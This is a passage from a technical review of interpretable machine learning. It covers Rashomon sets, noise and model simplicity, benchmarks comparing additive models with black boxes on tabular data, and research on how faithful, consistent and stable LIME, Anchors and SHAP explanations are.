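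To draw a conclusion about future cases, we need the *true* Rashomon set, which uses the error $L$ on all cases the model might meet and a tolerance $\gamma$. Suppose the error lies between 0 and 1 and at least one simple model belongs to this set. Then, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$\hat L(\hat f_1) \le L(f_2^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat f_1$ is the simple model with the lowest training error, $f_2^*$ is the best model in the larger class, and $n$ is the number of training cases. The good simple model has a true error of at most $L(f_2^*) + \gamma$. Its training error may be higher by chance, and the last term limits how much higher. The training error of $\hat f_1$ is at least as low. With 10,000 training cases and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. If there are few simple models, training error is also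 a fairly reliable guide to error on new cases, because few candidates could have fitted the data by luck.

Real interpretable models are not a random sample, however, and they might all lie in a part of the class where no model is good. Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial and offer another theorem, which instead assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it and that models close together have similar errors. The result depends mostly on the first assumption. A simple model close to the best one is nearly as accurate whatever the size of the Rashomon set, and a larger set only increases the number of such simple models.

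In the random-sample argument, "simple" only means "from a smaller class", so a list of 526 neural networks would qualify even if nobody could read any of them. No one can check whether the true Rashomon set contains a simple model, because that depends on unseen cases. But a bank can run several standard methods on its data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an interpretable model is worthwhile.

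### Why noise helps simple models

Many outcomes that organisations want to predict depend partly on chance. For example, no one can tell for certain from a prisoner's file whether that person will find a job after release. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that this noise explains why simple models so often do well.

One reason is that random errors in the recorded outcomes narrow the gaps between models' error rates. Suppose each outcome flips with probability $\rho$, which is less than one half. A model with error $e$ before the flips has error $e + \rho(1-2e)$ afterwards, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by $1-2\rho$. If $\rho$ is 20%, errors of 10% and 15% become 26% and 29%, and the gap falls from five points to three. A tolerance of three points would now let the second model into the Rashomon set.

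Semenova and colleagues describe how noise can lead analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another, so a low training error becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class is close to the best, so an even simpler model is more likely to be accurate enough.

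The researchers tested parts of this path by flipping outcomes in real datasets. On four datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell as they added noise. On 12 datasets, the number of near-optimal trees rose on average when they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes. They also found, on 19 datasets, that the Rashomon ratio was higher for shallower trees and for linear models with fewer terms. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. McTavish and colleagues showed that many of the trees are predictively equivalent, so counting them all overstates their variety.

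A readable model may still not match the best black box on a particular dataset. In the same experiments, noise also reduced the number of trees that worked best in a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. But an ensemble that shrinks from 500 trees to 200 is still far too large to read, even though it is simpler.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that analysts must simplify their models when the data are noisy, even if a complex process produced the data, because a complex model would fit the noise. As the dataset grows, chance errors average out, so analysts can use more complex models.

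The source of the noise also matters. If the outcomes are truly random, no model can predict the random part. But if the noise consists of clerical errors, the second model in the calculation above is still five points worse at predicting what really happened, even though a test against the faulty records shows a gap of only three.

### What happens on tabular data

Tabular data has one row for each case and one column for each feature, like a spreadsheet. Among the strongest interpretable models for such data are generalised additive models. They give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

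$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_k(x_k)$$

In an additive model, anyone can plot the curve for age and see how much being 40 adds to the score. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but an additive model could still lose a little accuracy on most datasets.

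A review of older comparisons supports the same conclusion. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected results on 430 datasets from 143 papers and found that neither type of model performed consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or more features. But most of these networks were tiny by current standards. Among those whose size could be worked out, the median network had 21 adjustable numbers, so the review provides little evidence about the best networks available now.

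*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It ran 16 types of model on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of features. For each method, the study calculated how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, then averaged these gaps. The table gives the mean gap for tuned models that average several versions of themselves. It also gives the number of datasets on which any version of each model came first.

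| Model | Type | Average shortfall | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 6.4% | 1 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 7.6% | 4 |
| TabPFNv2 | foundation model | 8.3% | 16 |
| EBM | additive model | 14.4% | 2 |
| Random forest | many trees | 14.9% | 1 |

For two-class predictions, the error is one minus the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A shortfall of 14.4% means that if EBM had an AUC of 0.900, the best method would have about 0.914. No model was best everywhere, so the leading models also have shortfalls, and EBM trails each of them by less than 14.4%. EBM also did slightly better than random forests, which Breiman had given an A+ for prediction.

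The comparison may slightly overstate EBM's accuracy. Its entry averages many fitted versions, and for classification an average of their probabilities is no longer a sum of curves. A readable version would probably do slightly worse. But fixed benchmarks don't measure one advantage that Rudin claims for interpretable models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that analysts should keep refining the data and the measure of success as they learn from a model, and a readable model may make mistakes in the data easier to find. Erickson and colleagues did no such refinement, and they acknowledge that better features could change the ranking.

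TabPFNv2 is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. It takes a new training table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without the usual fitting. Simple models used to look safest on small datasets, where a complex model had too little data to learn from. A foundation model gets around this by using what it learned from other tables. TabPFNv2 could run on only 33 of the 51 datasets, those with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, and it beat the other models there by a wide margin. On the rest, it received the score of an untuned random forest, so the table understates its strength. Two of the benchmark's authors helped to develop TabPFNv2.

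Newer foundation models have extended the lead. The industry analyst AIMultiple reports that on numerical datasets with at most 1,000 rows, the foundation model LimiX-2 averaged an AUC of 93.7%, against 91.2% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. On numerical datasets with more than 10,000 rows, LimiX-2 averaged 99.6%, against 97.0% for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. Logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models, but the second comparison shows that foundation models now beat strong black boxes too. In TabArena, combining all the models in a simulated ensemble gave better results than any single model.

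The accuracy lost also depends on which interpretable model the analyst tries. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on complicated interactions between features. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. An additive model with score $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$ would have to score (0,1) and (1,0) above a threshold and (0,0) and (1,1) below it. But both pairs of scores add up to $g_1(0)+g_1(1)+g_2(0)+g_2(1)$, so the model must misclassify at least one of the four inputs. A decision tree with two levels classifies all four correctly.

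*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting numbers. There was no stable ranking for predicting classes, and the characteristics of a dataset did not show which method would work. So a bank that finds one decision tree inaccurate has not shown that it needs a black box. But trying several methods takes time, and the models that aim for the simplest structure took significantly longer to train.

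For tabular data, an interpretable model is not necessarily less accurate than a black box. In TabArena, a version of EBM beat every black box on two datasets. But good evidence supports the weaker claim that interpretability usually reduces accuracy a little, and the loss has probably grown since foundation models appeared. The only way to measure the loss for a particular decision is to fit both kinds of model and compare them on held-out cases.

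### Images and text

Tables suit simple models because a column means the same thing in every row. A photo's features are the brightness values of its pixels, and the same pixel may show a cat's ear in one photo and a wall in the next. If the camera moves slightly, nearly every feature changes although the cat is still there. A reader would learn almost nothing from a curve for a single pixel. Words have more meaning on their own, but a linear model that only counts them must give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

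*Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that interpretability means something different for data such as images and may require visual explanations, but it denies that one must choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model, for images as well as tables. One way to defend this position is to build a neural network that compares parts of a photo with parts of its training photos and displays the matches. A person can look at the matches, but many layers of calculation still determine which parts the network treats as similar. Even if such a network is as accurate as an ordinary one, it is not interpretable in the sense that a small decision tree is.

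If "interpretable" means simple enough to read directly, the loss of accuracy on images and text is large. No small decision tree over pixels or short formula over word counts comes close to a large neural network at recognising objects or answering questions. The argument from noise is also weaker here, because people can usually tell from a photo whether it shows a cat, but no one can tell from a defendant's file whether that person will be arrested again.

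## Do black-box explanation tools report what the model does?

A hospital can test a neural network that reads scans by running it on many altered scans and seeing how the output changes. LIME and Anchors explain predictions this way, without looking inside the model. LIME returns a weight for each part of the input, while Anchors returns a rule. Whether they describe the model correctly depends on which altered inputs they use and what people conclude from the results.

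### How LIME works

LIME begins by dividing the instance into parts that a person can recognise, which need not be the features the model uses. In a text the parts are words, and in a photo they are patches of similar pixels. The tool then takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the instance, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photo, it greys out the patches.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output, such as the probability of flu.
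3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the recorded outputs, using only a few of the parts. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the instance, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that shows which parts the copy still has. LIME looks for the linear formula $g$, with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, that minimises

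$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

Suppose a model gives the review "not bad" an 80% chance of being positive, "not" alone 40%, "bad" alone 10% and an empty review 50%. If all four versions have equal weight, the best-fitting linear formula gives "not" a coefficient of 0.3 and "bad" a coefficient of 0, although deleting "bad" from the full review would halve the model's output. If each deleted word halves a version's weight, the coefficients become 0.43 and 0.13. The model is the same in both cases, and the coefficients differ only because the weights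 define "near" the original review differently.

A linear formula cannot express how the two words work together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing users the result. The choice of parts can also hide what the model relies on. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the label depends on the colour of the whole photo.

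LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. LIME only had to rank the right words near the top to reveal this problem, so its coefficients did not need to be exact.

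### What the coefficients mean

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) examines what LIME returns for a linear model, where the right answer is known. It studies the version of LIME for tabular data, which divides each feature's range into four boxes, each containing a quarter of the training data. LIME draws random values from all the boxes, records only whether each value falls in the same box as the value in the instance being explained, and fits a linear formula to these yes-or-no records.

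If the model multiplies feature $j$ by $a_j$, then with enough samples LIME's coefficient for that feature approaches a value that we can write as

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of the feature inside the instance's box and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is its weighted average in the other boxes. A feature that the model ignores has $a_j = 0$, so its coefficient is also zero. This is good news for LIME, because it will not invent an effect if the model is linear and the sample is large.

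The sizes of the coefficients are less trustworthy. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have equally strong effects. The bracket in the formula differs between features because it depends on where the instance lies, and it can be negative. If a model's output rises with income and an applicant's income is in the lowest box, LIME gives income a negative coefficient. This correctly describes the effect of being in that box but not the effect of earning more.

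The bracket can also be zero, in which case a real effect disappears from the explanation. In the same example, changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature's coefficient vanish, but not the first's. This can happen when the middle of the box lies between the feature's overall average and the instance's value. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that one box runs from 0 to about 0.67. For an instance at 0.45, a bandwidth of about 0.58 centres the weighted samples on the middle of the box. The averages inside and outside the box are then equal, and LIME's coefficient is zero however large $a_j$ is.

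The theorem assumes normally distributed samples and weights based on the ordinary distance between feature values. By default, LIME bases distance on how many features fall outside the instance's box. All values outside the box count equally for that feature, so changing the bandwidth no longer changes the coefficients of a linear model, at least without the penalty that LIME adds to keep coefficients small. The cancellation therefore shows that a plausible setting can hide an effect, but it doesn't show that this happens often with the default.

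*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version. It confirms that when the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's, but it also shows that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that cut the input space into regions, as trees do. For example, suppose a bank approves only applicants who earn at least 30,000, and LIME divides income into four boxes, the second running from 25,000 to 40,000. An applicant who earns 28,000 is refused purely because of income. If incomes are spread evenly within the second box, two-thirds of the values in it lead to approval. Of the other three boxes, one always leads to refusal and two always lead to approval, which is also two-thirds. Because the approval rate is the same inside and outside the applicant's box, LIME gives income a coefficient of zero.

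LIME has a better theoretical basis for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proved that its explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees over words. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that, for smooth models, the coefficient LIME gives a patch of an image is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients are another common type of score, which adds up a model's sensitivity to a pixel along a path from a baseline image to the real one. None of these results guarantees that the features with the largest coefficients are enough to produce the prediction.

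### How Anchors finds a rule

A LIME coefficient also doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. The word "not" pushes a prediction towards positive in "not bad" and towards negative in "not good", so a reader who has seen the explanation for one review cannot safely apply it to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to solve this problem by returning a rule with an estimate of how reliably it holds.

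The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions that the instance satisfies, one at a time. For each candidate, the tool draws random inputs that obey the rule, runs the model on them and calculates the share that keep the original prediction. It spends more samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart, then extends the most promising ones. The search ends when a rule very probably meets the required precision:

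$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \ge \tau$$

Here $A$ is the rule, $\mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)$ is the distribution of random inputs that satisfy it, and $\tau$ is the threshold, usually 95%. The tool can only estimate the precision, so the guarantee is also probabilistic. In a user study, people shown anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new instances more precisely and with less effort than people shown linear explanations.

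A rule that passes this test can still have exceptions, either because the threshold allows them or because the random inputs rarely include them.

### Checking a rule with a solver

With access to the model's internals, we can check a rule without sampling. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, illustrated this with a small boosted-tree model that classifies animals. It has seven trees, one per class, and each tree asks a single question. The class with the highest score wins. These are the scores for a pit viper and a toad:

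| Class | Question | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | Tail? | yes: −0.055 | no: 0.008 |
| bird | Feathers? | no: −0.055 | no: −0.055 |
| bug | Six legs? | no: −0.055 | no: −0.055 |
| fish | Fins? | no: −0.055 | no: −0.055 |
| invertebrate | Backbone? | yes: −0.055 | yes: −0.055 |
| mammal | Milk? | no: −0.054 | no: −0.054 |
| reptile | Venomous? | yes: 0.029 | no: −0.044 |

The model correctly predicts that the pit viper is a reptile. Anchors explained this prediction with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". The toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule also includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses.

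Ignatiev and colleagues find such failures automatically by translating the model into logical formulas. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement, such as "if the animal has a tail, the first tree contributes −0.055". Further formulas add up the scores for each class. They then include the rule's conditions and the requirement that a class other than "reptile" scores highest. They give these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. Any input that satisfies all of them is a counterexample to the rule. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule is sufficient.

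The solver can also find an abductive explanation by freeing one feature at a time, as in the procedure for shortening tree paths. For the pit viper, it found "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". Venom is not on the list because the reptile score of −0.044 would still be the highest without it.

### How often the explanations fail

Ignatiev and colleagues applied this check to boosted trees for five datasets, with 50 trees per class and up to three levels each. They tested an explanation for every distinct instance, from 778 in compas to 5,579 in adult. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) reported the same test for SHAP, which scores features by their Shapley values. The first three columns of figures give the share of explanations that were not sufficient. The last two compare the average length of an Anchors rule with that of the smallest sufficient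 set the solver found.

| Dataset | Anchors | LIME | SHAP | Features in Anchors rule | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| lending (bad loans) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| rcdv (reoffending) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 60.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| german (credit risk) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 63.0% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

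Explanation lengths help explain why the results for Anchors vary so much. On the lending data, one or two features usually determine the prediction, and Anchors finds them. On the german data, guaranteeing the prediction takes more than six features on average, but Anchors' rules have about two. A rule that short will almost always have an exception among the possible inputs.

The figures for LIME and SHAP need more caution, because neither tool is designed to return a sufficient set. LIME requires the user to choose the number of features, so Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the size of an abductive explanation that their own program had found for the same prediction. They tested whether the features LIME returned were sufficient. A failure shows that those features alone do not guarantee the prediction, but LIME's coefficients may still be right about how the output changes near the instance.

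Marques-Silva tests the informal claim that features outside an Anchors rule "do not matter", and the table refutes it. But the table doesn't show whether the rules met their 95% threshold, because the solver rejects a rule after a single exception.

### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often the rules fail. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals can only be −1 or 1, because such networks translate exactly into logical formulas. They then used a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has, to estimate what share of the inputs that obey a rule get the prediction it explains.

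They tested rules for 300 random instances from each of three datasets. Anchors estimated the precision of its rules at about 0.99 on average. The counts were lower by the following amounts:

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the adult data, the rules matched the model's output for only about two-thirds of the inputs they covered. The counter guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, but the paper cites tests in which the typical error was about 4%.

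Counting only nearby inputs narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, "nearby" included any input that satisfied the rule and differed from the instance in as many as half of the remaining features. Most of these inputs differ in close to half of those features, because there are more ways to change five features than to change one. The result is therefore weak evidence about very small changes.

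The gap could exist even if Anchors calculated correctly, because the counter treats all inputs in its range as equally likely, whereas Anchors estimates precision on random inputs meant to resemble the data. If the exceptions to a rule make up a third of all combinations of values but only 1% of realistic applicants, both 0.67 and 0.99 are correct. A user who sees "99% precision" needs to know which inputs the figure refers to, especially if the model will later be used on people unlike those in the training data.

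### Leaving out impossible inputs

Many of the solver's counterexamples could never occur, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) repeated the test without them in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They searched each dataset for rules with no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the marital status is married", and allowed only counterexamples that obeyed all these rules. This restriction cannot make more explanations fail, because a set of features that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for any subset of those inputs.

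The study covered 62 versions of 24 datasets. The table shows the average share of explanations that were sufficient, before and after the researchers excluded impossible inputs:

| Tool | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks | Decision lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 13.9% → 73.0% | 6.6% → 70.1% | 24.0% → 73.9% |
| LIME | 38.3% → 60.6% | 8.2% → 47.9% | 6.1% → 31.1% |
| SHAP | 72.9% → 93.8% | 58.9% → 95.0% | 49.5% → 91.7% |

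For Anchors on boosted trees, the share of rules that failed dropped from 86% to 27% when counterexamples had to satisfy the known constraints, so most of the failures depended on inputs that the data rule out. The 2019 figures are correct for the whole input space but overstate how often the rules fail on plausible inputs. Still, a 27% failure rate is too high for anyone who needs a guarantee.

SHAP's apparent advantage comes mostly from how Yu and colleagues converted scores into sets. For LIME and SHAP, they included every feature whose score had the right sign to support the prediction. This can produce a large set, and larger sets are more likely to be sufficient. For all three tools, most of the sufficient sets contained features, often many, that the solver could remove without making the set insufficient. The figures for LIME and SHAP are therefore not comparable with those from 2019,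 when LIME used a fixed number of features.

The new test may also be too lenient. Each mined rule held for more than 99% of held-out cases on average, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per dataset. A new applicant could easily break at least one of them, and the solver would then treat that applicant as impossible. The true failure rate for realistic inputs may lie between the two sets of figures.

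Excluding impossible inputs also shortens abductive explanations, as it did in the four-feature model. For boosted trees on the adult data, the smallest abductive explanation shrank from 5.0 features to 2.8 on average, but the smallest contrastive explanation grew from 1.1 to 2.1. In one of the paper's small examples, changing a man's marital status from "separated" to "married" alone alters the prediction. But his relationship is recorded as "not in family", which never occurs with "married" in the data, so a realistic change has to include both features.

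### Newer versions and exact alternatives

These measurements are several years old, but the results for Anchors probably still apply to its original code, which has changed little. As of April 2024, ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the code's last update as July 2022, a month after Yu and colleagues released their paper.

LIME is harder to assess because it now has many variants. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys them. For example, DSEG-LIME changes how the tool divides images into patches, and SurvLIME explains models that predict survival times. A failure rate measured on the original tool does not carry over to a version with different parts, samples or weights.

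For some models, it is also practical to compute an exact explanation instead of an estimate. In tests by Yu and colleagues, computing an abductive explanation for a boosted-tree prediction took 80 milliseconds on average, compared with 6 for SHAP, 98 for LIME and 351 for Anchors. A bank that owns its boosted-tree model can therefore get a guaranteed explanation about as quickly as an approximate one from LIME. But the solver needs access to the trees, so this doesn't help an applicant who can only see the bank's decisions. Exact explanations are also much harder to compute for neural networks. Ignatiev reported in 2020 that exact reasoning worked only for networks of modest size.

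## Do different explanation tools agree, and can an outsider check them?

Many data scientists run several explanation tools on the same prediction and look for what the results have in common, instead of computing an exact explanation. This makes sense if every tool approximates the same underlying explanation, in which case the tools should mostly identify the same features.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool per prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools conflict. One participant had seen a bankruptcy listed as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to grant it in another.

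Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features from two tools, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

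*Rank agreement* is stricter because it counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one tool's top three are income, age and debt, and the other's are income, debt and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Other measures also require the signs to match, or compare the complete rankings.

### How often the tools conflict

The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that needs only a model's inputs and outputs) and four tools based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes. They used two tabular datasets (COMPAS and German Credit), news sentences and photos. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

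For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two tools tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two tools share, looked better, but COMPAS has only seven features and the study compared the top five. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random rankings would average 0.71.

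The tools disagreed more on news sentences. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of tools. Random rankings of a 44-word sentence, about the average length, would score 0.02, so the tools agreed more than they would by chance, but still very little.

On photos, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both scored the same patches. Two gradient tools that scored single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the tools and on what they treat as a feature. Most of the disagreement cannot be due to too few samples, because the researchers used enough for the explanations to stabilize. On COMPAS, for example, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of features.

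In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a tool's theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation seemed more intuitive. Of the 14 participants who had run into such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

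Choosing the more intuitive explanation defeats much of the purpose of these tools. LIME's explanation of the atheism classifier, for example, was useful because nobody expected the word "Posting" to matter.

### Why two correct tools can disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common tools solve versions of one problem. Each looks for a linear formula $g$ that matches the model $f$ around the instance $x_0$:

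$$g^* = \arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the instance, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the formula matches the model after that change. The tools make different changes, and some match the model's outputs while others match its slopes:

| Tool | Change to the instance | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches features off, with more weight on copies near the original | outputs |
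| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with the weights that give Shapley values | outputs |
| Occlusion | singles out one feature at a time | outputs |
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds vanishingly little noise | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies the whole input by a number close to 1 | slopes |

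A model with a single feature is enough to produce a conflict. Let $f(x) = x^3 - x$, and suppose the instance is at $x = 0$. One tool tries inputs spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$ and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{a^4/5 - a^2/3}{a^2/3} = \frac{3a^2}{5} - 1$$

The slope is −0.85 with $a = 0.5$, so the feature seems to lower the output, but it is +1.4 with $a = 2$, so the feature seems to raise it. Both lines describe the model correctly over their own ranges. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output from 0 to −0.375, while raising $x$ from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 6.

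The choice of loss can also reverse the sign of the slope. With $a = 1.2$, least squares gives a slope of −0.14. A tool that matches slopes instead of values gives the average of $3x^2 - 1$ over the same range, which is $a^2 - 1 = 0.44$.

Han and colleagues generalised this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any formula in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. Then every explanation, however accurate near the instance, has an error of at least $d$ on some other neighbourhood. They prove this by choosing a neighbourhood that contains an input where the explanation's error is at least $d$.

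That neighbourhood may be far from any input the user cares about, so a tool can still be the best for a stated purpose despite the theorem. If the model is itself linear, $d$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that the tools disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually badly posed, and they ask researchers to report the choices behind each one. That is good advice for someone writing a paper, but a declined applicant who receives one explanation still doesn't know which question it answers.

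Explaining smaller groups of inputs separately can sometimes remove the conflict. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to features that interact and features that depend on each other. Suppose a model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that averages over $x_2$ gives $x_1$ no effect, while one that keeps $x_2$ at its value for the input being explained gives $x_1$ the effect $3x_1x_2$. If we split the data by $x_2$, the two methods agree within each half.

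Splitting the inputs in bicycle rental data into at most eight regions left 2% to 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the methods compared. The study compared pairs of methods that differ in only one respect, so splitting might not bring LIME and SHAP, which differ in more than one, as close together. If effects change smoothly, reducing the disagreement may also take too many regions for anyone to read.

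### One tool, two runs

The slopes of −0.85 and +1.4 would differ even with unlimited samples, so random variation is a separate problem. LIME draws new altered copies of the input each time it runs, so its explanation can change between runs. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that this instability is the most frequent criticism of the tool. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but only hides the variation.

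Explanations can vary little between runs of the same tool. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained each of 120 predictions repeatedly, using a random forest trained on census data. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and in the median case the top three features stayed the same.

Patel also rounded everyone's age to one of three values before passing it to the same model. When the three values represented age ranges of equal width, KernelSHAP's score for age moved by a median of 59 times its normal variation between runs, although the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. The median move was only about two percentage points of predicted probability, which may be too small to matter to a user.

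Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much less stable rankings on one dataset. They ran KernelSHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network, each time drawing 100 new records to supply values for missing features. On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, two runs produced different top features 42.9% of the time. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. When several features have similar scores, a small change can reorder them.

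One remedy is to replace the random records with a fixed summary of the data, made by clustering similar records. This made the explanations much more consistent between runs, but it also changed them. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from those based on all the training records by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons. With random records, they did so in 6%.

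Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested how far down a feature ranking the order can be trusted. They ran each tool 50 times per instance and measured how much the scores of different features overlapped across runs. If two features average 0.30 and 0.28, their order is reliable when each score typically varies by 0.001, but mostly luck when it varies by 0.05. For random forests, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's on 74% to 100% of instances, depending on the dataset. This test does not measure accuracy, since a tool that ignored the model and always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable.

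More samples reduce random variation but do not remove the effect of a tool's settings. *GLIME* (2023) tested LIME with different reference values, which stand in for the parts of an input that the tool removes. Even with more than 2,000 samples, LIME ranked the same feature first under two different references less than 70% of the time on average.

A tool may also give different explanations for models that make the same predictions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports for SHAP. Models that agree on every test case can still compute different functions, so different explanations are not necessarily a fault in the tool.

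### What agreement is worth

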